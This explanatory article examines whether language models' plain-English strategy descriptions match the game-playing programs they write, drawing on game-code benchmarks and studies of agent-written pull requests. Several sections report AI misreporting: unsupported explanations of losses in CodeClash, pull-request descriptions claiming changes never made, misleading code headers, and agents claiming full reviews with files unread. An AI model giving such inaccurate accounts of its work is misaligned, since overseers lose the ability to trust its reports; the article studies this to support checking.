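# Do language models' written strategy descriptions match the game-playing code they produce?

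## How a language model comes to write both a game-playing program and a description of it

A language model is a computer system that writes text, including working code, in reply to a prompt. It can play a game by reading the state of the game each turn and choosing every move itself, or by writing a program before the game starts that chooses the moves. A model that writes a program often also describes its strategy in plain English, for example that its units will raid the enemy's workers and retreat when hurt. Most people will look at the description rather than the code because it is shorter and much easier to read, but the code may not do what the description says.

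### Playing by writing code

The model is given the rules of the game and the documentation for a programming interface, the commands a program uses to observe the game and act in it. The model then writes and submits a program. During the match, the game engine runs the program repeatedly, each time giving it the current state of the game and carrying out the orders it returns. The model takes no part in the match. If another match follows, the model may read the logs of the last one and change the program.

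LLM Skirmish (February 2026) is a benchmark that works this way. Five models play one-on-one matches of a real-time strategy game, in which both sides gather resources, build units and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. Each side starts with a "spawn" (a building that makes new units), one military unit and three economic units, and wins by destroying the other side's spawn. If neither side has done so after 2,000 frames, a score decides the match.

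Before the first round, each model gets a file with the rules, documentation and instructions, plus two example strategies. It works in a general-purpose coding tool, where it can edit files and run commands, and then submits a script. Every model plays every other once in each of the five rounds, for 10 matches a round and 50 a tournament. From the second round on, each model also gets instructions for reviewing its match logs and can revise its script based on what it finds.

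The scripts are in JavaScript. According to the *LLM Skirmish* guide on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, a script needs a function called `loop()`, which the game runs on every tick. The guide's very short sample script builds units with two parts for moving and two for close-range attack, then sends them all to attack the enemy spawn. The script never checks a unit's health, so units never retreat.

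The organisers' software validates each script before it can play, and the model has up to three attempts to repair a failure. The validation command that ClawHub documents runs a short match and reports any error, such as an undefined name or a typing mistake. It can't detect that the model described a tactic but never coded it, because a program without the tactic still runs without errors.

In LLM Skirmish, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches, GPT 5.2 won 68, Grok 4.1 Fast 39, GLM 4.7 32 and Gemini 3 Pro 26. Revision between rounds made a large difference, sometimes for the worse. In a simulation that set all the scripts against each other, Claude Opus 4.5's average win rate rose 20% between the first round and the fifth, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 70% in the first round to 15% over the other four. These figures all measure play, and LLM Skirmish does not score how accurately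 a model describes its own script.

Other set-ups vary the loop. In Softmax's *grid wars*, four players submit complete programs each round. A fault such as a division by zero immediately kills the warrior, and the game reports the line number before the next round. Miseri's *I made a 'benchmark' where LLMs write code controlling units* describes a game with nine units a side and only two commands, one to move and one to shoot. The models choose what to log, so what they later learn about their programs depends partly on that choice. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station* (2026) lists several research projects that use the same method. In one of them, Code-Space Response Oracles, a model writes a program to play against a mixture of earlier ones, and a refinement is kept only if it raises the payoff, which, like a crash, depends on the program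 and not on the model's description of it.

### Harassment, retreat and kiting

Players of these games have names for the small manoeuvres that win or save units, and three of the names matter most here.

Harassment is a series of small attacks on the opponent's workers or weak units, meant to slow the opponent rather than win a battle. The *StarCraft II Game Guide*, from the game's developer, Blizzard, says the aim is to damage the enemy's economy or production, and usually not to destroy their army. *Micro (StarCraft)*, a page on the players' wiki Liquipedia, adds that harassment also forces the opponent to spend resources on fixed defences or keep troops at home. Coding this takes more than an attack command, because the program has to distinguish workers from soldiers, set some units aside for the raid and steer them around the enemy's army. *TStarBots* (2018), a paper on programs that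 play StarCraft II, describes one such rule, which builds two or three squads of Mutalisks (fast flying units), assigns each squad an enemy base, and sends it there by a detour to attack the Drones (workers).

Retreat means moving a unit away from enemies under a stated condition, usually low health. It pays because a damaged unit shoots as hard as a fresh one and a dead unit doesn't shoot at all. Battlematica's *Writing AIs*, from the manual of another programming game, has about the simplest version possible: a bot that closes in on the nearest enemy and fires, then flees once its shield is under 20%. A rule like that needs a way to pick a target, a health condition and a movement rule. In outline:

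```
for each of my fighting units:
    enemy = nearest enemy unit
    if unit.health < 40% of full health:
        move unit away from enemy
    else:
        move unit toward enemy
        attack enemy
```

Without the health test, the program would still run, but it would only advance and attack. Someone who watched a single match might not notice the difference.

Kiting means shooting while backing away, so that an enemy with shorter range keeps chasing and rarely gets to strike. Liu, Louis and Ballinger's *Evolving Effective Micro Behaviors in RTS Game* gives figures for a standard pairing in the original StarCraft. The Vulture, which shoots from a distance, has a top speed of 6.4, compared with 4.0 for the Zealot, which fights hand to hand. The Vulture's weapon needs 30 frames to recover between shots, and the Vulture can use that time to drive away.

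Liu and colleagues represent the behaviour with three numbers: how long the unit stands still after firing, how far from its target it starts to kite, and how far it then moves back. Two more numbers control the choice of target (how far around the current one to look for another enemy, and how weak that enemy must be to justify a switch), and a health threshold determines when the unit flees. They set the values with a genetic algorithm, a search method that builds new settings from the ones that did best in earlier trials. The values matter a great deal. If the backward distance is zero, for example, the Vultures stand still even though the program contains a kiting rule.

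In LLM Skirmish, a program's choice of units can rule out a tactic before the fighting starts. The benchmark takes its interface from Screeps, a game in which a unit can do only what its body parts allow, with separate parts for moving, harvesting, carrying, healing, close attack and ranged attack. A close-attack part reaches one square, and according to ScreepsPlus, a players' wiki, units built around it do badly against faster or longer-range ones. So a program that builds only close-attack units, as ClawHub's sample does, cannot kite (attack from range while backing away), however good its movement code. To check a claim about kiting, a reader would have to look at the code that builds units as well as the code that controls them in battle.

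LLM Skirmish sums up each model's favourite strategy in a phrase. Claude Opus 4.5's is "Kiting Rangers" and GLM 4.7's is "Focused Hunters". GLM 4.7's profile adds that it never implements kiting or formations and relies on choosing targets well and concentrating its fire. It still won about a third of its matches, so a program can play passably without kiting. These descriptions are the organisers' own and are not evidence of how the models would have described the same scripts.

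### Plans, comments, summaries and notes

"Description" here means any account in ordinary language that a model gives of its program's strategy. Models write these accounts at different times, and the timing affects what can go wrong.

A plan comes before the code that is supposed to carry it out. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan for a simple cooperation game in one call and turn it into Python in a second. They kept strategically wrong logic as long as the code ran. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), an earlier experiment with the same two steps, used one fixed model to code the plans of all the others, and the researchers fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear. To make such a fix, someone has to be able to see where the code differs from the intended strategy.

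A summary is written after the code and is supposed to describe what the code does. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a clear example, using programs that play MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research. The programs are written in a scripting language made for the game. One copy of a model receives a finished program and writes a high-level explanation without programming jargon, and another copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. Because the program is already finished when the model explains it, any error in the explanation is an error in reporting rather than a failure to carry out a plan.

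Comments are notes in code that the computer skips when it runs the program, so a comment reading "retreat when hurt" has no effect on any unit. A model writes its text from beginning to end, so a comment above a block of code is at first a short plan for that block. If the model later rewrites the block but not the comment, the comment describes code that no longer exists. Function names can mislead in a similar way, because a model can write a function called `retreatIfHurt` and never call it.

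Notes are messages that a model leaves for its own later use. Models write them in the CodeClash tournaments (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), where the prompt includes a warning that the models won't remember past rounds. A note that was accurate when written can be out of date a round later, once the model has rewritten its program.

The order in which a model writes the description and the program affects how to fix a mismatch between them. Suppose the description says "units retreat below 40% health" but the program has no health test. If the sentence was part of a plan, the program fails to carry out the plan and needs the test added. If it was part of a summary, the program may be as intended, and the sentence needs correcting. Someone who finds the sentence on its own, in a file beside the code, can't tell whether it was a plan or a summary. A chat reply can be even harder to interpret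 when it describes the strategy, gives the code, and then ends with a paragraph that may be based more on the opening description than on the code.

### Text, code and play

Checking a description means comparing the claims in the text, the instructions in the code, and the events of a match. A claim is one checkable statement, such as the sentence about 40% health. A missing tactic is one that the description includes but the program does not carry out.

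Text and code can disagree outright, as when only one of them includes a retreat. They can also disagree in degree or scope, as when a figure is 40% in the text and 20% in the code, or when the text covers all units and the code covers only the ranged ones. A description can also mislead by leaving out what the program lacks, since readers may assume abilities it never had. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which studies models that rewrite programs for a capture-the-flag game, starts from a 217-line program with two attackers and one defender, and notes that this program has no evasion, coordination or advanced tactics. Few people would think to ask a model what its program lacks.

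A description can match a program's code exactly and still not match its play, because the program may never act on a rule in the code. For example, in the StarCraft figures from Liu and colleagues, a Vulture has 80 hit points, and a Zealot strikes twice per attack for 8 damage each time. Suppose a program has a rule that Vultures retreat when they have fewer than 10 hit points left. Against a lone Zealot, a Vulture's health drops to 64, 48, 32, 16 and then 0. If both blows always land before the program next checks, it never finds a living Vulture with fewer than 10 hit points, so none retreats.

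A program can also appear to use a tactic that nobody coded. If it always shoots the nearest enemy, it will kill workers whenever they are nearest, and on a replay this can look a lot like harassment. Reading the code would settle that case, but it would help less with the Vultures, where a reader has to work out the damage figures or watch some matches.

The question is whether a model's description of its game-playing program is faithful, meaning that its claims are true of the program and it omits nothing that matters to how the program plays. No published study seems to have scored game programs against their descriptions claim by claim. The evidence comes from experiments that had models write game-playing code for other purposes, and from work on software outside games, where researchers have studied the match between text and code more closely.

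One view is that the description is good enough to rely on, because a capable model can turn a clear strategy into code that follows it, and a person can inspect the strategy before the program runs. The other view is that the description is only a claim about the program, and people shouldn't trust it until someone has checked it against the code and how the program plays.

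## The case for relying on the written strategy

One reason to rely on written descriptions is that a person can't approve every move of a program that acts faster than anyone can follow. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that many AI assistants share, and that slows down for everyone when too many of them use it heavily. Each assistant has to choose repeatedly between taking more for its own user and holding back. Users can realistically oversee only the policy, the general rule behind these choices. If a model has written the policy in plain English, a user can read it before the program does anything.

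### Reading the plan before the program runs

Willis and colleagues tried this approach on three games in which selfish play benefits the individual but harms the group. In the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or puts it into a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the unit. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which collapses if they take too much too quickly. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players learn how many of the others cooperated but not which ones.

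In the first call, the prompt gives a model the rules and asks for a particular kind of strategy, such as "altruistic" or "selfish". The model has to specify exactly when to cooperate and what to do in special cases like the first and last rounds. In the second call, the model turns this strategy into a program that takes the history of the game and returns one of the two moves.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for having the model write its strategy before coding it. First, the model can reason about strategy without also having to write code, and people can inspect the resulting plan before deployment. Second, poor coding is less likely to be mistaken for a strategic choice, because the model has already committed to a strategy.

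The argument for inspection is strongest when the alternative is a model that picks each move during the game, because users then have nothing to read in advance. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) write in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* that users can inspect a fixed strategy, test it for safety and robustness, and explore its possible consequences before they deploy it. Someone who asked for an altruistic strategy and finds "defect in the last round" in the plan can reject it without knowing Python.

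The method also works at scale. Willis and colleagues used three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to generate 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies per model for each game, 9,216 in all. Although they set the models to low reasoning to save money, nearly all the programs ran on the first attempt.

But the study shows only that inspection is possible, not that it works. Willis and colleagues measured how the programs play, partly by running each one against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a short game. They don't report anyone rejecting a strategy after reading its plan. When they simulate users copying each other's assistants, they even assume that users don't know their own assistant's strategy, because it is "typically opaque even to the user deploying it".

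The earlier experiment in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* checked whether strategies behaved as requested, but only on average. In repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma (two players, each of whom can cooperate or betray the other), GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in practically every round, while its aggressive strategies did so in only 30% of rounds. The researchers say they can't guarantee that every aggressive strategy behaves aggressively. That matters little for a study of populations, but a user who deploys a single program needs to know how that program will behave.

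### A program that runs may not follow its plan

Each program in the 2026 study had to be valid Python and run without errors on a set of sample game histories. If a program failed, the researchers discarded it and had the model write another from the same plan. They kept programs with faulty strategic logic because they wanted to study what models produce rather than a curated selection. That choice was sensible for their purposes, but it means the high pass rate is no evidence of how many programs follow their plans.

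Suppose a plan for the public goods game reads "contribute if at least half of the others contributed last round", and the model gets the comparison the wrong way round:

```
if share_of_others_who_contributed < 0.5:
    contribute
else:
    keep the unit
```

This program contributes when most of the others don't and keeps its unit when most of them do. It does the opposite of the plan, but it returns a legal move for every possible history, so it passes both checks. The checks in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), another project in which models write programs for social dilemmas, have the same limit. They block dangerous operations such as network access, then run the program for 50 steps to catch crashes.

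In *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, turn 110 plain-language descriptions of simple two-player games into programs that encode the rules. They measured separately whether the programs ran and whether they were correct. Almost all the programs were valid code. When the description gave the payoffs as numbers, 86% of each model's programs encoded the right game, and most of the failures were crashes. Only 2% of Claude's programs and 4% of GPT-4o's ran properly but had the wrong payoffs.

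When the description gave the payoffs only in words ("they receive minor sentences"), the share of correct programs fell to 67% for Claude and 68% for GPT-4o. Another 12% of Claude's programs and 23% of GPT-4o's ran properly but were wrong. The worst results were for Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that some descriptions named the winner without saying that the other player loses. So a vague description can produce a mismatch even when the model doesn't contradict it.

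The same study also tested descriptions of strategies rather than rules, and those results support relying on plans. The models had to code five strategies, each described in one or two sentences, such as starting with a default move and then doing the opposite of whatever the opponent did last. GPT-4o got all 25 of its programs right and Claude got 23 of 25. The test was fairly lenient because it mostly compared a program's total payoff over four rounds with the expected total. A program could match that total and still go wrong in situations that didn't arise in those rounds. Still, if models from 2024 could do this, a current model should rarely fail to code a short, exact plan. A plan to harass workers and retreat when hurt is much harder to code because it leaves so much for the model to fill in.

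Rare situations also cause problems when a model writes code for a game's rules and a search program uses that code to choose moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that such code can accurately predict the results of randomly chosen moves and still not be good enough to play with. A set of sample histories could miss a fault in a strategy program in the same way.

### Using descriptions in place of code

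If descriptions are a sound basis for understanding a program, someone with only the description should be able to do something useful with it. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, although they designed it for another purpose. In their Google DeepMind system, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro builds up a collection of programs that play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws.

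In each of 20 rounds, the system plays the programs in its collection against each other and calculates an equilibrium, a mixture of them that no program in the collection beats on average. The model then writes a new program to beat that mixture, and the system adds it to the collection. The prompt includes either the opponents' source code or a description of their behaviour that a model wrote after reading the code. One reason to use descriptions is that in a complex game, the full code of all the opponents might not fit into a prompt.

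The model either gets one attempt at each new program or can refine it. With refinement, if the program loses to the mixture on average, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times.

At the end, Hennes and colleagues tested the resulting strategies against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, which range from one that always plays rock to the competition winners. Their aggregate score rewards a strategy for doing well on average and penalises it for having a weakness that one opponent can exploit:

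aggregate score = average result against all 43 opponents − size of the loss to the worst one

A program's score is its average result plus its result against its worst opponent, where a result is throws won minus throws lost. For example, refined programs whose author saw code averaged 159.8 and lost by 37.7 to their worst opponent, so they scored 122.1. Refined programs scored 67.7 when the author saw descriptions instead, but programs written in a single attempt did better with descriptions (63.5) than with code (−54.3). Hennes and colleagues suggest that a large amount of source code is hard to deal with in one go, and that a summary makes the task more manageable.

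It would be easy to conclude that code is better with refinement and descriptions are better without it, but the fuller results are less tidy. The 122.1 comes from a version in which the model saw only the five opponents with the most weight in the mixture, while the 67.7 comes from one in which it saw them all. These are the aggregate scores for every combination:

| Opponents in the prompt | Refined, code | Refined, descriptions | Single attempt, code | Single attempt, descriptions |
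|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the mixture | 84.5 ± 26.1 | 67.7 ± 21.4 | −54.3 ± 118.7 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| Top five | 122.1 ± 9.8 | −44.3 ± 105.7 | 30.9 ± 51.0 | 55.8 ± 40.0 |
| Above a minimum weight | −125.8 ± 101.6 | −26.4 ± 54.2 | 7.4 ± 45.0 | 46.9 ± 48.9 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. Hennes and colleagues don't define the ± values, but they are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the average. They can't be standard deviations, because no run out of five can be more than two standard deviations from the average. The best refined run with descriptions of all opponents scored 128.1, which exceeds the average by almost three times the ± value of 21.4.

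If so, most of the differences between code and descriptions could be chance. With all opponents in the prompt, code leads by 16.8 after refinement, with a standard error of about 34. For single attempts, descriptions lead by 117.8, with a standard error of about 119. Descriptions lead in all three single-attempt comparisons, but I think that is only suggestive.

Having any description at all made a much clearer difference. Programs written in a single attempt scored −478.9 ± 70.2 when the prompt contained nothing about the opponents, and 63.5 ± 11.4 when it included descriptions. Their average results were almost the same (135.3 without descriptions and 130.2 with them), but the programs written without descriptions lost to their toughest opponent by 614.2, compared with only 66.7 for those written with them. So the descriptions contained information that another program's author could use,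 mainly to avoid being exploited.

Hennes and colleagues used only descriptions when they moved to Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game. Their best version scored 44.9 ± 4.1 against three test opponents, compared with 39.8 ± 0.3 for a strategy computed to be close to unbeatable. They didn't run a poker version with code, so the two kinds of input can't be compared in this game.

None of this shows whether the descriptions were true. If a description says an opponent's memory is eight moves when the code uses five, the same counter-strategy may still work, in which case the error would not affect the score. Refinement can also hide errors, because the model is given its program's results against the real opponents and can correct for a misleading description. Nobody compared the descriptions with the code claim by claim. The descriptions also summarize finished programs, so they are not evidence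 that programs follow plans.

The rebuilding experiment in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* comes closer to testing whether an explanation is accurate, because the model rebuilds each program from the explanation alone. For 20 MicroRTS programs, the rebuilt version chose the same action as the original in about 94% of game states. A different program picked at random from the same collection matched the original in 73%. That figure is high partly because so many actions in any match are workers gathering resources. The experiment provides the best quantitative evidence that a model can describe a game program accurately.

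This evidence is limited because the researchers kept the best of five rebuilds for each program, and a search algorithm, not a language model, produced the originals. Accuracy also depended on tidy code. When the researchers added 23 lines that didn't change how a program played, the match fell to 73%, no better than the random program.

### Whether commented code explains itself

Supporters of this approach also argue that the program itself is readable. Hennes and colleagues contrast their programs with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned values that nobody can read as a strategy. A model can write code with comments and a header describing the strategy at the top, and a reader can then trace any decision. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a forerunner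 of the system, with a checkers demonstration in which users can inspect how the programs change from round to round.

As evidence, Hennes and colleagues explain how their best programs work. They didn't measure whether the comments were accurate or whether ordinary programs were as easy to follow. Relying on selected examples is common in the field. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* notes that researchers usually present particular programs and declare them interpretable.

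Hennes and colleagues print two of the programs in full, so anyone can compare the headers with the code. The rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent. Its header describes predictors that look back up to eight moves and a voting rule that raises each predictor's score to the fifth power, and the code contains both. The header also describes one predictor as the most critical. This predictor guesses which of five methods the opponent is using to predict the program's own moves and works out a reply. For one of the five, however, the code stores its records under one kind of label and looks them up under another, so it finds nothing and makes no prediction, but raises no error.

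The poker program's header is less accurate. It describes a strategy based on a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to how passive or aggressive the opponent is. The code has no such parameter. The word appears only in the header and in a note on a function that only records which seat the program has. The program actually counts the opponent's past actions and uses those counts to estimate the expected winnings from each move. Hennes and colleagues describe this correctly in their analysis, which doesn't mention bravery. The code is readable, as they argue, but someone who read only the header would misunderstand the strategy.

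Willis and colleagues print six programs for the public goods game that they chose as typical of each model and attitude. Two of the programs have misleading headers. According to its header, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective program keeps a strong bias towards cooperation "across all conditions", but it contributes only 25% of the time when fewer than a tenth of the others contributed in the last round. The header of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish program mentions "cooldowns" after rounds with little cooperation, but omits the harsher rule that the program never cooperates again after two such rounds in a row. These headers come from the coding step, so the original plans may not have had the same faults.

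In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a model wrote Python programs to control metal rolling. The paper points out that an expert can check each decision and adjust it before deployment. The best program has a "conservative" branch that never runs, because an earlier line handles every case that would reach it. The researchers found this by reading the code. But one search produces dozens of candidate programs, too many for people to read closely, so they used an automated audit.

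## The case for treating the written strategy as an unverified claim

Reading the code exposed the misleading poker header and the unused branch in the metal-rolling program. People who distrust written strategies expect more faults like these, because playing the game does not correct them. The game engine runs only the code, so a false description has no effect on how well the program plays. If a mistake in the code crashes the program or loses the match, the model has a reason to fix it, but a false description can remain for any number of rounds.

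On this view, only the code and the play show what a program does, and a description is mainly useful as a list of things to check. If a description says "Units retreat below 40% health," a reader can look for a health test in the code and for hurt units moving away in a replay. The argument holds even if models don't lie and most descriptions are right, as long as some are wrong in ways that matter and a reader can't tell which ones from the text.

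### Unsupported explanations in CodeClash

The largest body of evidence from game-playing code comes from CodeClash, the tournaments in which models leave themselves notes to use later. Yang and colleagues had eight models compete in pairs at six games, including poker, a tank battle and a grid-based survival game called BattleSnake. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in every game, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

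Before each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program. In each turn, it writes a short passage of reasoning and a command, then receives the command's output. It also has the logs of earlier rounds, which cover hundreds or thousands of games against the same opponent, so it can usually find out why it lost.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge from the transcripts whether anything the model had seen, such as a log or a trial game, gave it a reason for its edits in each round. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, the edits had no such basis in more than 65% of rounds, and for o3 in almost 80%. Many models read only the first lines of a log, or worked out their win rate in the last round, which shows that they lost but not why.

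GPT-5 also checked for explanations of losses that the transcript didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one in more than 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Typically, a model read only the part of a log before the deciding moment and then stated why it had lost. A claim counted only if it was concrete, mattered to winning and was stated as fact rather than as a guess, so "my bot is working perfectly" was too vague to count.

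The last question was whether the model had tested its changes by playing trial games or writing tests for the new behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in about one round in five, even though the prompt suggested both kinds of test.

The counting rules probably make the models look more careful than they were. A round in which a model didn't edit its main program counted as both well founded and tested, and such rounds became more common later in the tournaments. The rates of unsupported explanations, however, may be too high, although Yang and colleagues conclude that their rates are conservative. Three of the researchers labelled 100 transcripts by hand, and when GPT-5, the judge, disagreed with them about these explanations, it was slightly more often because GPT-5 had flagged something they hadn't.

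These findings are related to the question of whether descriptions match programs, but they don't answer it because they concern untested edits and explanations of results. A model can accurately describe a retreat rule it had no good reason to add, or misdescribe a change it tested thoroughly. Even testing may reveal little about tactics, because a new version could beat the old one in trial games without ever retreating.

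Models' descriptions of their code may also be more accurate than their explanations of losses. The model has just written the code, and most of these programs are short enough to read in full, whereas the logs run to gigabytes. A model that guesses at what a log contains may still describe its own code accurately.

CodeClash could have tested how often models misdescribe their programs, because its instructions to GPT-5 included separate categories for unsupported claims about how the player's code behaves and about which edits the model has made. But the published rates cover only claims about the reasons for losses. Counts for the other two categories would come much closer to measuring how often the descriptions are wrong.

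Notes and old versions of a program can pile up quickly during the tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average, and never used about 18 of them after the round in which it created them. One of its BattleSnake folders held 52 files by the fifteenth round, including notes, analyses and backups of the main program. Anyone who opened a strategy note in that folder would first have to work out which version of the program it described.

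All eight models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Models have become much better at coding since then, so the rates could well be lower now.

### Programs that run but don't follow instructions

In CodeClash the models chose their own strategies. Omissions are easier to spot when a person tells the model what its program must do. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) reports on a tournament with instructions of this kind, in which the programs run delivery companies. Two companies bid for 50 parcels one at a time, the lower bidder gets each job, and each company then plans routes for its two vehicles. GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepThink R1 each wrote ten programs, which competed against 17 that people had written before such models existed.

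The models made few syntax errors but many logic errors. Some programs ran over the time limit, although the prompt stated the limit and the template included code to enforce it. Some tried to load a vehicle beyond its capacity. Others won parcels and never delivered them. In one version of this fault, the program removed parcels from a full vehicle while revising its routes and then didn't assign them to another vehicle.

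The researchers found these faults by running the programs, and the models often couldn't repair them. Some programs still ran over their time limit after 5 to 15 rounds of showing the model the error and getting new code back. The only remedy was to start from scratch, so the researchers had to generate many more than 40 programs to get 40 that worked.

A fault that is harder to notice appeared in a preliminary exercise, where the models had to find the best delivery route with A*, a standard search method that relies on an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate must never exceed the true cost, or the search may discard the best route. The prompt stated this requirement several times, but three of the four models broke it on their first attempt. One Claude program met the requirement at first but no longer did after the researchers asked for a bug fix.

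Suppose the description of such a program read "uses A* to find the cheapest route". The program does use A*, and its route delivers every parcel. It would pass a check like the one Willis and colleagues applied, which required valid code and a run without errors. Only the word "cheapest" is false, and someone would have to inspect the estimate or compare the route with a better one to discover that.

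People wrote the instructions in this experiment, and nobody scored the models' own descriptions. The results therefore show that a model can leave out behaviour its instructions plainly require, but not whether it would then claim to have included it. The best-known result, that simple hand-written programs beat 33 of the 40, is about how well the programs played, and a program can lose because it faithfully follows a poor strategy.

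The published example closest to a missing retreat is in *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes programs for small StarCraft II battles. One copy of a model plans a strategy, a second turns it into Python, and a third, the critic, reads the results and suggests changes. The critic also decides whether to revise the plan or the code, so it has to judge which one is flawed.

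A diagram of the system includes a sample of the critic's comments. The critic labels the code a basic "hit-and-run" tactic and flags an "inconsistent retreat mechanism" that runs only under a particular condition. It recommends a retreat that responds to more of what is happening in the battle. The program therefore did have a retreat, but one that the critic judged to work too rarely. The example is only an illustration, and Deng and colleagues don't report how often the critic found a difference between plan and code.

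The system searches for programs that win. It found programs that won at least 90% of test battles on 19 of the 23 maps, but it failed completely on the other four. If a program leaves out half the plan and still wins, it counts as a success and the search can end there. The win rates therefore don't show how much of each plan the code implements.

In a hypothetical example, a model describes a program that harasses workers and retreats when hurt, but the code does neither. Nobody seems to have published such a case, although each fault it would require has turned up in some form.

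### Pull requests that claim changes nobody made

Research on ordinary software has compared text and code more directly, and on a much larger scale. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a description that other developers read before they accept or reject it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, which use a language model to edit code and run commands. The researchers flagged the descriptions of 406 (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code.

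Nobody could read that many by hand, so the researchers gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part checks whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A score below 0.61 counted as clearly inconsistent.

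If a description claims new tests but no test file has changed, the file-type part can fall to 0. Even with perfect scores for scope and task type, the total is then 0.6, which is low enough for a flag. If only scope or only task type scores 0, the total can still reach 0.7, which is too high for a flag.

None of the three parts checks what the code does. A pull request for a game program with the description "add retreat below 40% health" could get a perfect score if it made a change of suitable length to the combat file, even if that change contained no health test. The method is good at catching descriptions that mention the wrong kind of work, but it would fail to detect most missing tactics.

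To check the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were misaligned, was 0.742. Its recall, the share of misaligned cases it flagged, was 0.548. These figures work out to 42 misaligned pull requests, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19. It also wrongly flagged 8 others.

The true rate is therefore probably higher than 1.7%. If the same precision and recall hold for the whole collection, about 2.4% of the pull requests were clearly misaligned. If unflagged pull requests throughout the collection were clearly misaligned as often as those in the sample, the figure is about 4.6%. Neither estimate is exact, because the researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of scores rather than at random.

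The 1.7% leaves out partial mismatches, which is a more serious problem for applying it to game programs. Gong and colleagues counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated the rate. A description that names five tactics, four of which are in the code, would probably count as partly aligned.

The researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned cases by type of error. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or incomplete text. Five smaller types made up the rest. The score had already flagged most of the pull requests they read for this purpose, so the shares partly reflect which errors the score detects well. Still, the most common error is equivalent to a strategy description that claims a tactic the code doesn't contain.

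The agents differed a great deal:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flagged ones accepted | Others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and 74.0% of its misaligned descriptions claimed changes that it hadn't made. Many of these may be unfinished jobs rather than false reports. If an agent opens a pull request, writes what it is going to do and then stops, it has left a plan, and a reader who takes it for a summary will think it is false. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases like "I'm starting to work on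 it". Developers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 pull requests, as one would expect if many were abandoned drafts.

By contrast, developers accepted 107 of the other agents' 172 flagged pull requests. About a quarter of flags are false alarms, and in other cases the reviewer may have noticed the error and liked the code anyway. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that someone always catches a bad description before the code goes into use.

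### Reports by the agents of 2026

More recent work on software has looked at the reports that agents write when they finish a task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

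These percentages are far higher than 1.7%, partly because they cover only runs in which the agent had already left work undone, and they count silence about the gap as misleading. The pull-request score covers all kinds of work and counts only clear mismatches. For someone reading about a game program, the higher figures are useful because they indicate how likely the model is to mention something the program lacks.

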